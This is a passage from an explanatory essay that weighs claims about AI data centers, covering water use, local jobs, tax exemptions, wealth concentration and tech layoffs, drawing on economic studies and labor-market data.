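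Developers can avoid most of this water use by cooling with air or recirculating the water, as Google chose to do in Uruguay, though these methods may use a little more power.

### Local jobs and taxes

Data centers employ many people during construction but few afterward. Project Jupiter's developers promised about 2,500 construction jobs and 750 permanent ones. If they spent the full $165 billion, that would be $220 million for each permanent job. A county that mainly wants employment could get more jobs per dollar invested from almost any other business.

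The best estimate of permanent jobs comes from Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, whose results appear in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. They compared places that got a data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. Data center counties were already growing faster than others, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the data center some growth that would have happened anyway. They found roughly 100 to 200 additional jobs in a typical county. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent, which benefits owners but not renters. The modest result is more notable because Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings.

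Yue and Zeng are more optimistic. They found that employment eventually rose by about 3.5 percent after a county's first data center opened. Almost all the gain was in metropolitan counties, where contractors, suppliers and skilled workers were already nearby. The effects on jobs and wages in rural counties were negligible. The comparison counties had no data center, and most had probably never attracted a proposal, so some of the difference may reflect growth already under way in the counties that got one. Both studies suggest that a data center is unlikely to bring a boom to a rural county.

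Taxes are a much better argument for data centers. According to Masley, Loudoun County collects about $1.3 billion a year from them, around half of its tax revenue, while they take up about 3 percent of its land. This lets the county keep homeowners' property taxes thousands of dollars lower. But Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centers cost the state an estimated $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, and Virginians in counties without data centers help pay for it while getting much less back than Loudoun's residents do.

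The exemption would be worth its cost if companies would otherwise have built elsewhere. Bahar and Wright doubt that the largest companies would have. In counties with hyperscale data centers, state incentives came to only about 2 percent of construction spending, and the companies chose sites for power, land and fiber. For colocation centers the figure was 62 percent, so incentives may well decide where companies build them. Yet colocation centers brought fewer kinds of jobs, and they are the ones that Rana, Kaps and Netessine linked to higher power bills. A state that wants to cut its subsidies should probably start with them. Maine has gone further, with a law that denies state tax incentives to all data centers.

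### Wealth and layoffs

Hao's claim that AI makes the rich richer is largely right about ownership. The richest tenth of American households own close to 90 percent of the shares that households hold, so most of the gains from rising technology stocks go to them. Power companies have gained too. Kay and colleagues estimate that data centers moved about $5.6 billion from electricity buyers to generators in competitive wholesale markets between 2021 and 2025. But people who own no shares also benefit from AI. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, and a student who gets free help with calculus is better off in a way that wealth statistics don't measure.

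Hao's explanation of the technology layoffs is harder to judge. She says the companies are cutting jobs to help pay for AI and are betting on later automation. In her view, the cuts are "not, in fact, a representation of what AI can currently do," and companies in other industries are using AI to justify speeding up layoffs.

In January 2026, Meta planned at least $115 billion of capital spending for the year. If each of the 8,000 people it laid off in May cost $400,000 a year, the company would save $3.2 billion, less than 3 percent of the planned spending. The layoffs may reassure investors that Meta is watching its costs, but they can't pay for the data centers. The explanation that Meta is betting on automation has better support, since Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged to employees that the company was using its own workforce to train AI.

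Hao's claim about current capabilities is wrong for programming. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes proposed per developer doubled, and the company didn't have to undo a larger share of them.

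Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, published in September 2026. If each developer released 30 percent more, a company could release as much as before with 23 percent fewer developers, so today's AI could make up for a cut of a tenth. That doesn't prove AI was Meta's reason, and a company could instead keep everyone and release more software.

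Hao's explanation works better outside the technology industry. Only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to census figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than the year before. An executive who blames AI for layoffs at a company that reported no effect is probably either betting on future gains from AI or making an excuse.

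One would expect chatbots to replace customer service workers first. Revelio Labs, which analyzes workforce data, reported in October 2026 that call center employment worldwide was 5.3 percent below its peak of December 2023, after more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, but the timing is weak evidence that chatbots caused it. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. The Philippine outsourcing industry, whose workers CODE AI represents, has not shrunk yet. Its trade association says it added about 60,000 people in 2025, according to The Straits Times.
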